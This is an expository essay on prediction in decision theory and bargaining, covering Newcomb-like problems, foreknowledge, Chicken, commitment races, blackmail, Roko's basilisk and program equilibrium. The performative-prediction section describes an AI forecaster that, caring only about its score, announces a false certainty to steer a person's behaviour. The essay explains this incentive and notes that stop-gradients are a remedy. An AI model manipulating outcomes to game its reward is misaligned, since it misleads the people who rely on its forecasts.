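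### Forecasters that gain from their influence

Machine learning researchers study such forecasts under the name "performative prediction". In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider an AI system whose probability forecasts are scored for accuracy and influence what happens. They assume a "strictly proper" scoring rule, under which a forecaster with no influence on the outcome gets its best expected score only by reporting the probability it believes.

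Influence can remove this incentive to be honest. A common rule of this type penalizes a forecast by the square of its error, so announcing p costs (1 − p)² if Jones mows and p² if he doesn't. With the response f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, the expected penalty is:

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.9 − 2.4p + 2.2p²

This is lowest at about p = 0.545, not at the correct 0.5625. If the forecaster announces 54.5%, the real chance is 57.3%, so the forecast is wrong. But Jones is slightly easier to predict, because 57.3% is further from an even chance than 56.25%.

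The distortion is small because Jones resists the forecast. Suppose instead that he tends to go along with it, so that f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. The only correct announcement is then 50%, which has an expected penalty of 0.25. But if the forecaster announces 100%, the real chance rises to 80% and the expected penalty falls to 0.2. A forecaster that cared only about its score would therefore announce that Jones was certain to mow, knowing that there was a one-in-five chance that he wouldn't. (Announcing 0% would do equally well.)

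The title of Treutlein and Hudson's paper names one way to avoid this, a "stop-gradient". It makes training ignore a forecast's effect on the outcome, so the system learns only to move its forecast closer to the probability that results. In both examples, the system would stop adjusting its forecast at the fixed point. This removes the reward for steering Jones, but forecasts can still influence people. With trackers there may be several fixed points, such as a bank run and no run, and accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one to another.

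### An appointment with Death

Defying a forecast is much harder for someone who cannot find out what it is. In an old tale that Somerset Maugham retold in 1933, a servant sees Death in the market in Baghdad, mistakes her gesture for a threat and flees to Samarra. Death later explains that she was only surprised to see him in Baghdad, because she had an appointment with him that night in Samarra.

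Gibbard and Harper turned a version of the tale into a decision problem known as Death in Damascus. A woman must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death has already forecast which city she will choose and will be waiting there, and she dies if they meet. If she could read the forecast in Death's appointment book, she would go to the other city, so the forecast would be wrong whichever city it named. But she can't read it, and knows only that Death's forecasts are correct 99% of the time.

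A causal decision theorist treats Death's location as fixed but has to estimate it, and her best evidence is what she herself is inclined to do. The table shows her chance of surviving in each city, given how likely she currently thinks she is to go to Aleppo:

| Chance that she goes to Aleppo | Estimated survival in Damascus | Estimated survival in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.2% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
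| 10% | 10.8% | 89.2% |

If she leans toward one city, the other looks safer. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a causal decision theorist who has settled on taking both boxes still thinks that is the better choice. Fischer reports that Sobel, who favored two-boxing, thought the Samarra problem had no rational solution because the agent could not ratify any choice on reflection.

Other causal decision theorists, including Brian Skyrms and James Joyce, say she should keep revising her estimates as she deliberates. When one city begins to look safer, she leans toward it, which makes it look less safe. Her estimates settle at 50%, where the two cities look equally good, and she may then pick either.

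Evidential decision theory avoids the instability. Whichever city she chooses, her chance of surviving given that choice is 1%, so if she is already in Damascus, she should stay and save the cost of the journey. Levinstein and Soares reach the same conclusion using functional decision theory, because Death's forecast depends on the output of her decision procedure.

Suppose someone offers her, for a small fee, a coin toss that Death cannot predict. If she uses it to pick a city, she has a 50% chance of surviving. Arif Ahmed argues that she should obviously pay. But a causal decision theorist whose estimates have settled after deliberation already thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving in either city, so she sees no benefit in the coin and keeps her money. Of the people who reason like her, 99% die, compared with half of those who pay. She can correctly answer, as two-boxers do, that tossing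 the coin would not make Death go anywhere else, but she also knows that she will almost certainly die if she chooses for herself.

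## Does foresight help or hurt in bargaining?

Death benefits from forecasting which city the woman will choose, because it can wait for her there. Theologians disagree about whether God could similarly use foreknowledge for providence, which means guiding events toward his purposes. Their dispute depends on exactly what the forecaster knows, which matters just as much to a bargainer who can predict the other side.

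### Is simple foreknowledge any use to God?

It seems obvious that knowing the future would be useful. A host who knew how many guests would turn up could buy the right amount of food. But simple foreknowledge covers only what will in fact happen, and some open theists argue that it would give God no more control than he would have without it. John Sanders reached this conclusion after comparing the two views across seven areas of providence in *Why Simple Foreknowledge Offers No More Providential Control* (1997). Hasker (2009), in *Why Simple Foreknowledge Is Still Useless*, defends it with an argument about the order in which things explain each other:

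1. If God bases a decision on his foreknowledge, the foreknowledge comes before the decision in the order of explanation.
2. If God's foreknowledge includes a decision, the decision comes before the foreknowledge.
3. So if God's foreknowledge includes all his decisions, he cannot base any of them on it.

Suppose God foresees that Saul will be an unfit king, and so arranges for David to make his name by defeating Goliath. Complete foreknowledge already includes David's victory and God's part in it, so Hasker concludes that God has nothing left to decide.

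Hunt (2009), in *Contra Hasker*, uses a game of rock-paper-scissors between God and Satan to argue that foresight can help. God silently picks first, Satan then chooses freely, and God reveals his pick. Without foreknowledge God might lose, but if he foresees that Satan will choose scissors, he picks rock and wins.

Hunt thinks Hasker's argument treats two pieces of knowledge as one. God picks rock because he knows that Satan will choose scissors, and God knows that he himself will pick rock because he has decided to. The first piece of knowledge comes before God's decision, and the second comes after it. Hunt compares Hasker's argument to a proof that no man can be both a father and a son, since he would have to be born both before and after "that person", where the phrase refers first to his child and then to his father.

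Dean Zimmerman, an open theist himself, has also argued that simple foreknowledge would be useful if it existed. *Et Tu, Zimmerman?* (Hasker 2024) discusses an example in which Adam and Eve face temptation at the same moment in distant parts of the Garden of Eden. God looks ahead to see how Adam responds before deciding which kind of fruit to offer Eve. God could instead use Eve's response to make a decision about Adam, but he could not do both, because each decision would then depend on the other.

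Zimmerman accepts the general rule that a decision cannot depend on a belief about a future event if that event depends on the decision. (He also worries about explanatory loops that might rule out simple foreknowledge altogether, but Smith (2012), in *On Zimmerman’s ‘The Providential Usefulness of “Simple Foreknowledge”’*, argues that the view can escape.)

The rule excludes more than it might seem to. In 1940, calm weather and fog helped the Allies evacuate their troops from Dunkirk, and many people gave God the credit. Perhaps God foresaw the German encirclement and arranged the weather in response. Hasker objects that the weather beforehand would have affected how both armies moved, so many details of the encirclement God foresaw would depend on the weather he arranged because of it.

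*Divine Providence and Simple Foreknowledge* (Hunt 1993) describes a less disruptive option, in which God spoils a consignment of sausage and gives the German air force food poisoning. Hasker replies that rotting sausage gives off gas and heat, and nobody can guarantee that these have no effect on the encirclement. Hunt's better answer is that God needs to know only that the Allies will be encircled, not every detail of how. Hasker rejects this too, arguing that God's belief still comes from the particular event, which could not have been the same event if anything leading up to it had been different.

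Hunt seems right that a rough forecast can be useful even if the details would change. But to use it safely, God would have to know that the Germans would encircle the Allies whether or not he spoiled the sausage, which is more than knowing that they will.

Hasker's favorite objection is that complete foreknowledge makes the whole future definite, including God's own acts, so God has no options even if he ignores most of what he knows. This seems to prove too much, because Hasker grants for the sake of argument that people can be free although God foreknows what they will do. If they can have options when the future is definite, it is unclear why God cannot.

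### Knowing how someone would respond

In Hunt's game, Satan chooses without seeing God's move, so God needs to know only what Satan will do. Bargaining usually works differently because each side responds to the other. A buyer who foresees that he will get a car for $8,000 does not learn whether the seller would have taken $7,000. The forecast also doesn't help him decide what to offer, because it already includes his offer.

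With middle knowledge, the buyer would know how the seller would respond to every price. That would be much more useful than simple foreknowledge, and Hunt accepts that middle knowledge would give God more control. Decreeing everything would also give God more control than simple foreknowledge does. Frigerio and De Florio (2021), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Providence*, describe the choice among such views as a trade-off between human freedom and God's government of the universe.

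The philosopher Alexander Pruss tries to derive some knowledge of how people would respond from simple foreknowledge. He considers Jesus's prediction that Peter would deny him. Peter had presumably forgotten the prediction by the time bystanders questioned him, so it made no difference that he could notice. Pruss proposes that a difference a person cannot notice does not affect what that person freely chooses. If so, God can foresee Peter's actual denial, infer that Peter would deny Jesus with or without the prediction, and decide on that basis to make the prediction.

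Hasker doubts the principle. Peter remembered the prediction moments later, so it had left some trace in his brain, and such traces may influence a choice without a person noticing. Even if Pruss is right, his method identifies only the acts that would make no difference to someone, and a bargainer mostly wants to know which acts would.

### Dividing $100

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder some share of $100, in whole dollars. If she accepts, they divide the money that way. If she refuses, neither of them gets anything. A proposer who cares only about money and can forecast her response to every offer will make the lowest offer she would accept:

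| Responder's policy | What she gets | What the proposer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Accept $1 or more | $1 | $99 |
| Refuse less than $40 | $40 | $60 |
| Refuse less than $99 | $99 | $1 |

Foresight helps the proposer more against some responders than others. Suppose half of all responders would accept $1 and the other half insist on $40. A proposer who cannot tell them apart averages $49.50 by offering $1 and gets $60 by offering $40, so he offers everyone $40. A proposer who can forecast their responses averages $79.50. The extra money comes entirely from the more accommodating responders, who now get $1 instead of $40.

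A causal decision theorist is one of the accommodating responders. Once someone has offered her $1, refusing cannot raise the offer, so she takes it. A good forecaster will know this in advance. An evidential decision theorist also takes the dollar, since she already knows what the offer is. A functional decision theorist refuses because she thinks the offer depends on her policy, which is also why she leaves the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent.

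Her policy works only if she would actually follow it. If she announces that she will refuse less than $40 but would in fact take $1, an accurate forecaster offers her $1. The proposer also has to notice the policy. If he misses it and offers $1, she refuses and loses only that $1, so insisting on $40 earns her more on average than accepting $1 if proposers notice more than one time in 40.

The policy also fails if the proposer has a better alternative. If he can make $70 elsewhere, he will not offer more than $30, even if he knows she will refuse. It also fails against a proposer with a policy of his own, such as never offering more than $30. If all other proposers offer whatever the responder insists on, insisting on $40 is better than insisting on $30 only when fewer than a quarter of proposers have that policy. Foresight gives both players a reason to be stubborn, and they may get nothing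 if both are.

### Why an all-knowing driver has to swerve

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. Driving straight while the other swerves is the best outcome, worth 4. If both swerve, each gets 3. Swerving alone is worth 2, and a crash is worth 1. In this version, one driver is a superior being who foresees what the other, a human, will do. The being's payoff comes first:

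| | Human swerves | Human drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Being swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Being drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the human drives straight, the being foresees it and swerves, because swerving gets it 2 and crashing gets it 1. If the human swerves, the being drives straight and she gets 2. A human who knows about the being's foresight therefore drives straight and gets 4.

Foresight can hurt the player who has it, which Steven Brams called the paradox of omniscience. There are 78 structurally different games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams finds that in six of these games, including Chicken, a superior being's foresight guarantees the human's best outcome and an inferior one for the being. Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken*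 accordingly advises anyone who meets an omniscient alien to challenge it to this game.

The being would prefer not to play Chicken. A commenter in the online discussion *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that if there is a God, he does not play it. But *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) points out that a player cannot avoid the game if the other insists, because refusing to play amounts to swerving.

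The paradox arises only if the human knows about the being's foresight. If the being kept its foresight secret, it would never crash, and it would get a payoff of 4 whenever the human swerved. The being is at a disadvantage because its move depends on the human's move and she knows it. A being without foresight would be in the same position if it watched her throw her steering wheel out of the window.

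A being with middle knowledge might do better. If it knew that its human opponent would swerve on learning that it was going to drive straight, it could commit to driving straight first and tell her. This would not work against a human who would drive straight whatever she learned.

How accurate does a fallible forecaster have to be before a person should drive straight at it? Suppose the payoffs are in dollars, except that a crash costs $100. The forecaster swerves if it expects the human to drive straight and drives straight if it expects her to swerve, and it is right with probability p. Her expected payoffs are:

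- Drive straight: 4p − 100(1 − p) = 104p − 100
- Swerve: 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p

Driving straight is better than swerving only if the forecaster's accuracy, p, is above about 98.1%. At 99% accuracy, driving straight earns $2.96 on average, compared with $2.01 for swerving. At 95%, driving straight loses $1.20 on average. The paradox can therefore arise with a fallible forecaster, but the forecaster must be very accurate when a crash is very costly.

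### Can the superior being escape?

Brams thinks that different rules could save the being. In his theory of moves, the players start at some outcome and take turns deciding whether to change what they are doing. The game ends when the player whose turn it is decides to stay put, and only the final outcome counts. Brams (2001), in *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis*, describes the mutual compromise in Chicken as stable under these rules, because farsighted players have no reason to leave it:

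1. Suppose both are swerving, for 3 each, and the human switches to driving straight. The being now has 2 and she has 4.
2. The being switches to driving straight as well, which threatens both with 1.
3. The human prefers 2 to 1, so she goes back to swerving. The being now has 4 and stops there.
4. The human foresees that she would end up with 2, so she does not switch in the first place.

The same reasoning keeps the being from switching. But the argument works only if the players can pass through the worst outcome without suffering it. That may be reasonable for a trade dispute, in which each side can impose tariffs and later withdraw them, but not for drivers, who cannot make another move after they crash.

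Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in normal games. He adds that other divine properties can also put a player at a disadvantage, and that omniscience can help. If each player tries to give the other the best outcome, both may end up worse off, but an omniscient player would avoid this.

### Racing to commit

In the game of Chicken, a player who convincingly commits to driving straight always wins against a rational opponent, according to *Elements of Game Theory*. Learning programs can reach a similar outcome. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), pairs of programs that could predict each other played the game repeatedly. When neither took account of how the other was learning, one learned always to drive straight and the other always to swerve. When both did, one could get its opponent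 to swerve almost every time while mostly driving straight itself. In one of these experiments, the winner was the program that gave more weight to how its opponent would adjust.

If the first to commit wins, everyone wants to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that this can lead agents to commit too soon, with disastrous results. He is concerned with "consequentialists", meaning agents that do not care how their present options came about. Such an agent gives in when that is its best remaining option, even if someone deliberately arranged things that way. Others therefore gain by committing against these agents, so each such agent has a reason to commit before anyone else does.

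When agents can forecast each other, one can effectively move first without acting first. Suppose Ann decides to demand $60 of the $100 without considering what Bob will do. Bob forecasts her decision and settles for $40, even if he announces his demand before she does. Ann may therefore gain by committing before she has thought about Bob at all. But if Bob does the same and also demands $60, neither gets anything. Knowing less about each other makes both agents harder to exploit, but it also makes their commitments more likely to clash.

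*A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox* (Weber, 2016) treats Newcomb's problem as a game in which the agent is unsure about the order of moves. The agent takes one box if her confidence in the superior being passes a threshold, and otherwise takes both.

Kokotajlo thought the danger might be especially serious for AI systems that can modify themselves, since they could make commitments that are very hard to undo. Yudkowsky expects that sufficiently capable systems would probably avoid such races, but others who have worked on the problem disagree. An agent can try to protect itself by ignoring commitments made to exploit it. But this policy is also a commitment, and if the other agent has already committed, they crash.

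*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally recommended a simple defense, not simulating the other side until one has committed. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and said commitment races might remain a serious problem, but still thought the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between two commitments from becoming disastrous.

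### Making clashes less costly

Yudkowsky has suggested limiting the damage by refusing bad offers only some of the time. Suppose a responder thinks $50 each is fair. If the proposer offers $40, keeping $60 for himself, she accepts with 80% probability. He then averages $48, less than the $50 he would get from a fair offer. If he tries to keep $70, she accepts with 70% probability, and he averages $49.

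The proposer cannot gain by exploiting her, but if he sincerely believes that $60 is his fair share, they still reach a deal four times out of five. A responder who always refused less than $50 would get nothing from him. Her method requires a random device that he cannot forecast, because otherwise he could wait for an occasion on which she was going to accept $1.

The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed another approach in 2021, which they call a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Theirs is "safe" because it does so however the players, or the agents bargaining for them, would otherwise have behaved. Suppose two people send AI agents to divide $100, and a failed negotiation leads to a costly fight. They could agree that if the fight would have broken out, the agents will walk away instead:

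| What the agents do | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both compromise | $50 each | $50 each |
| One insists and the other gives way | $80 and $20 | $80 and $20 |
| Both insist | Each loses $50 | $0 each |

Neither person does worse in any row, so they can accept the agreement even if they disagree about how likely each row is. But the agents must keep bargaining as if failure still meant a fight. If they insist more often because failure is now less harmful, the agreement may leave someone worse off. People can try to prevent this by giving the agents instructions that keep their incentives the same, but each side must be able to check the other's instructions.

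In 2024, Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé extended the idea to computer programs that can read each other's code. A program can include a rule for renegotiating if its first demand clashes with the other program's. Under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, they proved that each player prefers a program that is willing to renegotiate. Each player can then be sure of at least their worst payoff from any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In Chicken that payoff is 2, instead of the 1 from a crash. They also proved that renegotiation cannot guarantee more than this, so the players may still compete for the 4.

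### When one player can simulate the other

Brams's being foresees everything without giving up any payoff. In 2023, Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and learn what they will do. They proved that if the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who might be simulated, the option to simulate can make both players better off.

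For example, Ann can invest with Bob's AI agent or walk away. If she invests and the agent is honest, she and Bob each gain $10. If it cheats, she loses $10 and Bob gains $20. Without simulation, the agent would cheat, so she walks away and both get nothing. Now suppose she can pay $1 to simulate the agent before deciding. There is a stable outcome in which the agent cheats 10% of the time and she simulates it half the time:

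- If Ann invests without simulating, she averages 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8. If she simulates and invests only when the agent is going to be honest, she averages 0.9 × $10 − $1 = $8.
- If the agent is honest, Bob gets $10. If it cheats, it gets away with it half the time, so he averages 0.5 × $20 = $10.

Neither can do better by changing what they do. Ann does not simulate every time because the agent is usually honest, and the agent is usually honest because she might. (Walking away is still stable too. If the agent always cheated, she would not pay $1 to confirm it.)

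Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer also proved that simulation can leave both players worse off. Suppose Bob is a merchant who can take either of two roads to town or stay at home, and Ann is a bandit who also has a stall in town. She can watch only one road. If she meets Bob, she robs him, gaining $6 and costing him $2. If she misses him, they trade in town, which gives her $2 and him $6. When Bob picks a road at random, Ann averages $4 and he averages $2. If she could foresee his road at no cost, she would rob him whenever he travelled, so he would stay at home and neither would get anything.

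Bob could solve his problem by tossing a coin whose result Ann could not foresee. In trust games, however, unpredictable randomness can do harm. In a 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues found that the benefits of simulating the other player may disappear if the simulation reveals only the odds of each act and not which one that player will perform.

### Threats that depend on a forecast

People often make a threat only because they expect it to work. In their 2017 paper on functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer who has information that would incriminate both her and the agent. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She starts the program only if she forecasts that the agent will pay.

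Once the program is running, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend paying, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. A perfect predictor therefore blackmails people who follow either theory. A functional decision theorist would refuse, so the predictor does not blackmail her.

If the blackmailer makes mistakes, refusing is risky. Let p be the probability that she forecasts the agent's response correctly, whether the agent's policy is to pay or to refuse. Someone who would pay loses $1,000p on average. Someone who would refuse loses $1,000,000(1 − p) on average, because the blackmailer sometimes starts the program by mistake. Refusing is better only if p is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%, whereas one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is better once p is above 50.05%. At 99%, a refuser loses $10,000 on average and a payer loses $990.

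These figures make refusing look worse than it probably is. The blackmailer also loses $1,000,000 if she is wrong, so she should not start the program unless she is more than 99.9% sure that the agent will pay. Refusing is riskier against someone who loses little by carrying out a threat, because they have less reason to predict carefully.

Refusing does not help if the threat does not depend on the forecast. A blackmailer who threatens everyone will threaten the refuser too, and may carry out the threat. When God threatened Nineveh, its people would have gained nothing by refusing to repent if he would have destroyed the city despite their refusal. Schwarz makes a related objection to functional decision theory. Blackmailers usually leave refusers alone, but that is little comfort to someone who already faces a threat and could end it with a small concession.

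A blackmailer who meets people with a policy of refusal also has a reason to commit to making threats regardless, so that refusal no longer deters him. This is another commitment race, in which each side tries to commit first. Tobias Baumann, who studies how AI conflict might cause suffering, has proposed a way to make the result less harmful. A person could give her AI agent a "surrogate goal", such as preventing anyone from destroying a worthless token, and make it care about this as much as about her safety. Blackmailers might then threaten the token instead of her. If the agent refused and they carried out the threat, nobody would be hurt. For this to work, blackmailers must believe that the agent really cares about the token, and threatening it must be at least as effective as threatening her.

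### Roko's basilisk

In 2010, a user called Roko described a stranger kind of threat on the forum LessWrong. He imagined an otherwise benevolent superintelligent AI that would punish people who had known it might exist but had not helped create it. People who foresaw the punishment would then have a reason to help. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills people who look it in the eye. According to a later account by Rob Bensinger, Roko meant it as an argument against building such an AI.

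Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea for five years, which made it far better known. He rejected the argument but worried that readers might obsess over it and that some variant might work.

The simplest objection is that once the AI exists, punishing people can't change whether they helped to create it. An AI that chose policies instead of single acts might still punish them, since its policy of punishing might be what had led people to help. But that requires people in the past to have forecast its policy well enough for their behavior to depend on it. Nobody today can inspect or simulate an AI that hasn't been built. People can only imagine one, and they would imagine the same thing whether or not the real AI was going to punish anyone, so it would gain nothing by punishing them.

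Even someone who could forecast the AI's policy might refuse to give in, which would make the threat as pointless as blackmailing a person who never pays. There is also no particular reason to expect this AI rather than one that punishes people who *did* help. Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists, has the same problem, since there might instead be a God who punishes people for believing out of prudence.

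## When does it pay to commit, if the other side can read intentions?

A promise, like a threat, can fail because the person who made it may have nothing to gain by carrying it out when the time comes. If others can see this in advance, they will not rely on the promise.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an example in 1984. A man's car has broken down in the desert, and he will die unless someone takes him to town. A driver offers him a lift for $100, which he can pay only after they arrive. Both men care only about themselves, and the driver is good at telling what people will do. Once the traveler is in town, he will have no reason to pay. He knows this, so he cannot sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves him behind.

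The traveler would do better if he were someone who would pay. Suppose he values his life at $1 million and the driver judges him correctly with probability p, whichever kind of person he is:

- If he would pay, he gets $999,900 × p on average.
- If he would not pay, he gets $1,000,000 × (1 − p).

Being the kind of person who pays is better once p is above 50.0025%, so the driver only has to predict slightly better than chance. But this calculation is about what kind of person to be, and it doesn't obviously give the traveler a reason to pay after he has arrived, when keeping the $100 can no longer leave him in the desert.

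### A reward for intending

In Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle, the reward depends only on the intention, not the act. A billionaire will pay a woman $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will arrive in the morning, and she can keep it even if she never drinks.

Most people would gladly drink the toxin for $1 million. But by tomorrow afternoon, the person offered the money will either have it or have missed it, and drinking will only make her ill. She can therefore be confident she will not drink, and it seems nobody can intend to do what they are confident they will not do. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, notes that philosophers disagree about what the obstacle is. It may lie in the nature of intention or in what it is rational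 to intend.

The billionaire pays for the woman's intention at midnight and does not need to forecast whether she will drink the toxin the following afternoon. If she could sincerely intend to drink it and then change her mind, she would get the million without getting sick. The same trick would work on a driver who could read only the traveler's present intention, but not on one who could foresee what the traveler would do in town.

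The puzzle is also easier if the billionaire's test can make mistakes. Wapner (2024) replaces Kavka's perfect test with a lie detector and puts the accuracy of current methods at roughly 70% to 80%. At 75%, a woman who falsely says she intends to drink the toxin has a one-in-four chance of passing, worth $250,000 on average, without having to drink it. If she could sincerely intend to drink it, her chance would be worth $750,000, but she would be ill for a day if she then did.

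### Contracts, drugs and plans

The simplest remedy is outside enforcement. The traveler could sign a contract or hand over his watch as security, so not paying would cost him more than $100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes everyday versions, such as a retirement account with a penalty for early withdrawals. Odysseus went further and had his crew tie him to the mast so he could not follow the Sirens.

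People can also change their own dispositions. In another of Parfit's examples, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational and tells the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber's best option is to flee before the police arrive. Superstition may have a similar effect in ordinary life. A woman who feared that taking the billionaire's money without drinking would jinx her might have no trouble intending to drink.

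Kavka rules out both remedies. The woman may not arrange outside incentives or hire a hypnotist to implant the intention. That leaves the possibility that drinking the toxin would itself be rational, which David Gauthier and Edward McClennen both defended. On their view, a rational act is one that follows from the way of deliberating that serves the agent best, and people who stick to good plans do better than people who reconsider at every step. (Functional decision theory supports paying the driver for a related reason, since his forecast may depend on the traveler's decision procedure.)

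Michael Bratman also thinks that rational people should normally stick to their plans, but he asks whether they would regret abandoning them when they look back at the end. This supports keeping to a savings plan, which people tend to regret abandoning. It gives much less support to drinking the toxin, because a woman who kept the money and poured the toxin away would have little to regret.

### How readable do people have to be?

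In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier applied this approach to cooperation by comparing two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for herself, given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them. Gauthier thought people were "translucent", meaning others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

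His argument is easiest to follow in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose they get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always pays $1 more, so straightforward maximizers defect. Constrained maximizers cooperate when they judge that the other player is constrained too. If each judgment is correct with probability a, the average payoffs are:

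| | Meets a constrained maximizer | Meets a straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximizer | 1 + a | a |
| Straightforward maximizer | 3 − 2a | 1 |

Let r be the share of people who are constrained. A constrained maximizer then averages a + r, and a straightforward one averages 1 + 2r(1 − a). Being constrained pays if:

a > (1 + r) / (1 + 2r)

The rarer constrained people are, the more accurately they have to judge one another. If 90% of people are constrained, they have to be right about 68% of the time. If half are, they have to be right more than 75% of the time, and if only 10% are, about 92%.

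One objection is that, in these calculations, people benefit from *looking* constrained, so someone who could pass as constrained while always defecting would do better than either type. Gauthier's argument therefore depends on the disposition being hard to fake, a psychological claim that may be less true of some people than of others.

Critics also deny that acts are rational just because they result from a useful disposition. The man with the safe was sensible to take the drug, but that did not make it rational for him to tell a robber to shoot his children. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that Gauthier fails to show that if it is rational to intend to drink the toxin, it is also rational to drink it. He also rejects the argument that an intention binds people in the way a promise to themselves would.

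Threats cause a further problem. Threatening retaliation may be a good plan if it will probably deter an attacker, but if the attack comes anyway, retaliating may only do more harm. For this reason, Gauthier restricted his view in a 1994 paper, holding that people should carry out a plan only if they end up better off than if they had never made it. On this view, the traveler should still pay, because he is alive, and the woman should still drink, because $1 million is worth a day's illness. But someone whose threat has failed should not carry it out, so anyone who can read this disposition has no reason to fear the threat.

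### Choosing in projected time

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who defended Weber's Calvinist, gave a different reason for keeping a commitment to someone. In ordinary reasoning, which he calls "occurring time", an agent treats the past as fixed and chooses among possible futures. In "projected time", she treats other people's earlier expectations as depending on her choice. If she were going to act differently, they would have expected that and acted differently themselves. Like Plantinga, Dupuy does not claim that her choice causes anything in the past.

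Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, turned this idea into a method for solving games. In one of their examples, Peter moves first and can either stop or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can return the favor or betray him:

| | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter stops | 0 | 0 |
| Peter trusts, Mary returns the favor | 1 | 1 |
| Peter trusts, Mary betrays him | −1 | 2 |

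Game theorists usually solve such games by backward induction, which starts with the last move. Mary prefers 2 to 1, so she would betray Peter. He expects this and stops, so both get 0, although both would have preferred 1.

Fourny and his coauthors ask instead which outcome could still happen if both players knew about it in advance:

1. Suppose both knew that Peter would trust Mary and that she would betray him. Peter would then stop, because 0 is better than −1, and the betrayal would never happen. So it cannot be the outcome they both foresee.
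2. Without the betrayal, Peter gets 1 by trusting Mary and 0 by stopping, so he trusts her.
3. Mary returns the favor, because that is the only outcome left, and both get 1.

According to Fourny and colleagues, Mary will not betray Peter once he has trusted her. She reasons that if she had been going to betray him, he would have foreseen it and she would never have had the opportunity. They call this the reasoning of a one-boxer. But Mary already knows that Peter has trusted her, much as an agent facing transparent boxes can see the million. In both cases, evidential and causal decision theory favor taking the extra gain, so many one-boxers would betray him.

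Dupuy treated the principle almost as a moral rule. According to Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), the rule was that people should never do anything they would have been unable to do if others had anticipated it.

The two methods can differ even more in longer games. Suppose a referee keeps adding dollars to a pot, and two players take turns deciding whether to take it and end the game or leave it for the other player. By backward induction, the first player takes the pot at once. In a version where the loser also gets a growing amount, perfect prediction leads the players to leave the pot until the last turn. Backward induction also relies on what rational players would do at stages they would never reach, an oddity that Fourny and colleagues think their method avoids.

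They prove that in every game of the kind they consider, exactly one outcome survives, and no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Fourny extended the method to games in which players move simultaneously. It sometimes gives no solution for these games, but it gives one for the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Each player can guarantee $1 by defecting, which rules out the two outcomes in which somebody gets nothing and leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Cooperating now guarantees $2, so both cooperate.

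### When the prediction can be wrong

The proof for games like Peter and Mary's requires that players see all earlier moves, that nothing happens by chance and that nobody is indifferent between two outcomes. It also requires that both players know what the outcome will be, and that they would still have predicted correctly if the choice had been different.

Fourny and colleagues point out that prediction does not have to be perfect, as long as both players believe it is. If Peter believes this but Mary does not, he trusts her, she betrays him and he loses 1.

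Suppose instead that Peter is right with probability p about whether Mary would betray him, and trusts her only if he expects her to return the favor. Her average payoff is p if she would return it and 2(1 − p) if she would betray him, so she does better by being trustworthy if p is above two-thirds.

Peter also has to consider how common trustworthy people are. If he is right 90% of the time and half of all people are trustworthy, he gains 0.8 on average whenever he trusts someone who seems trustworthy. If only 5% are trustworthy, about two-thirds of those who seem trustworthy are betrayers, and he loses about 0.36 on average. He should then not trust Mary even if she seems trustworthy, which leaves her with no incentive to be trustworthy. At 90% accuracy, he gains on average from trusting people who seem trustworthy only if more than 10% of people are trustworthy.

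### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can make intentions readable in a more literal sense. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move for its owner. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

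This removes the traveler's difficulty, because a player cannot reconsider after submitting a program. It also lets causal decision theorists cooperate, since their choice of program causally influences what the other program does.

The simplest example is a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. If both players submit it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both programs cooperate, and if one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects. But even an extra space in one program's code makes both defect.

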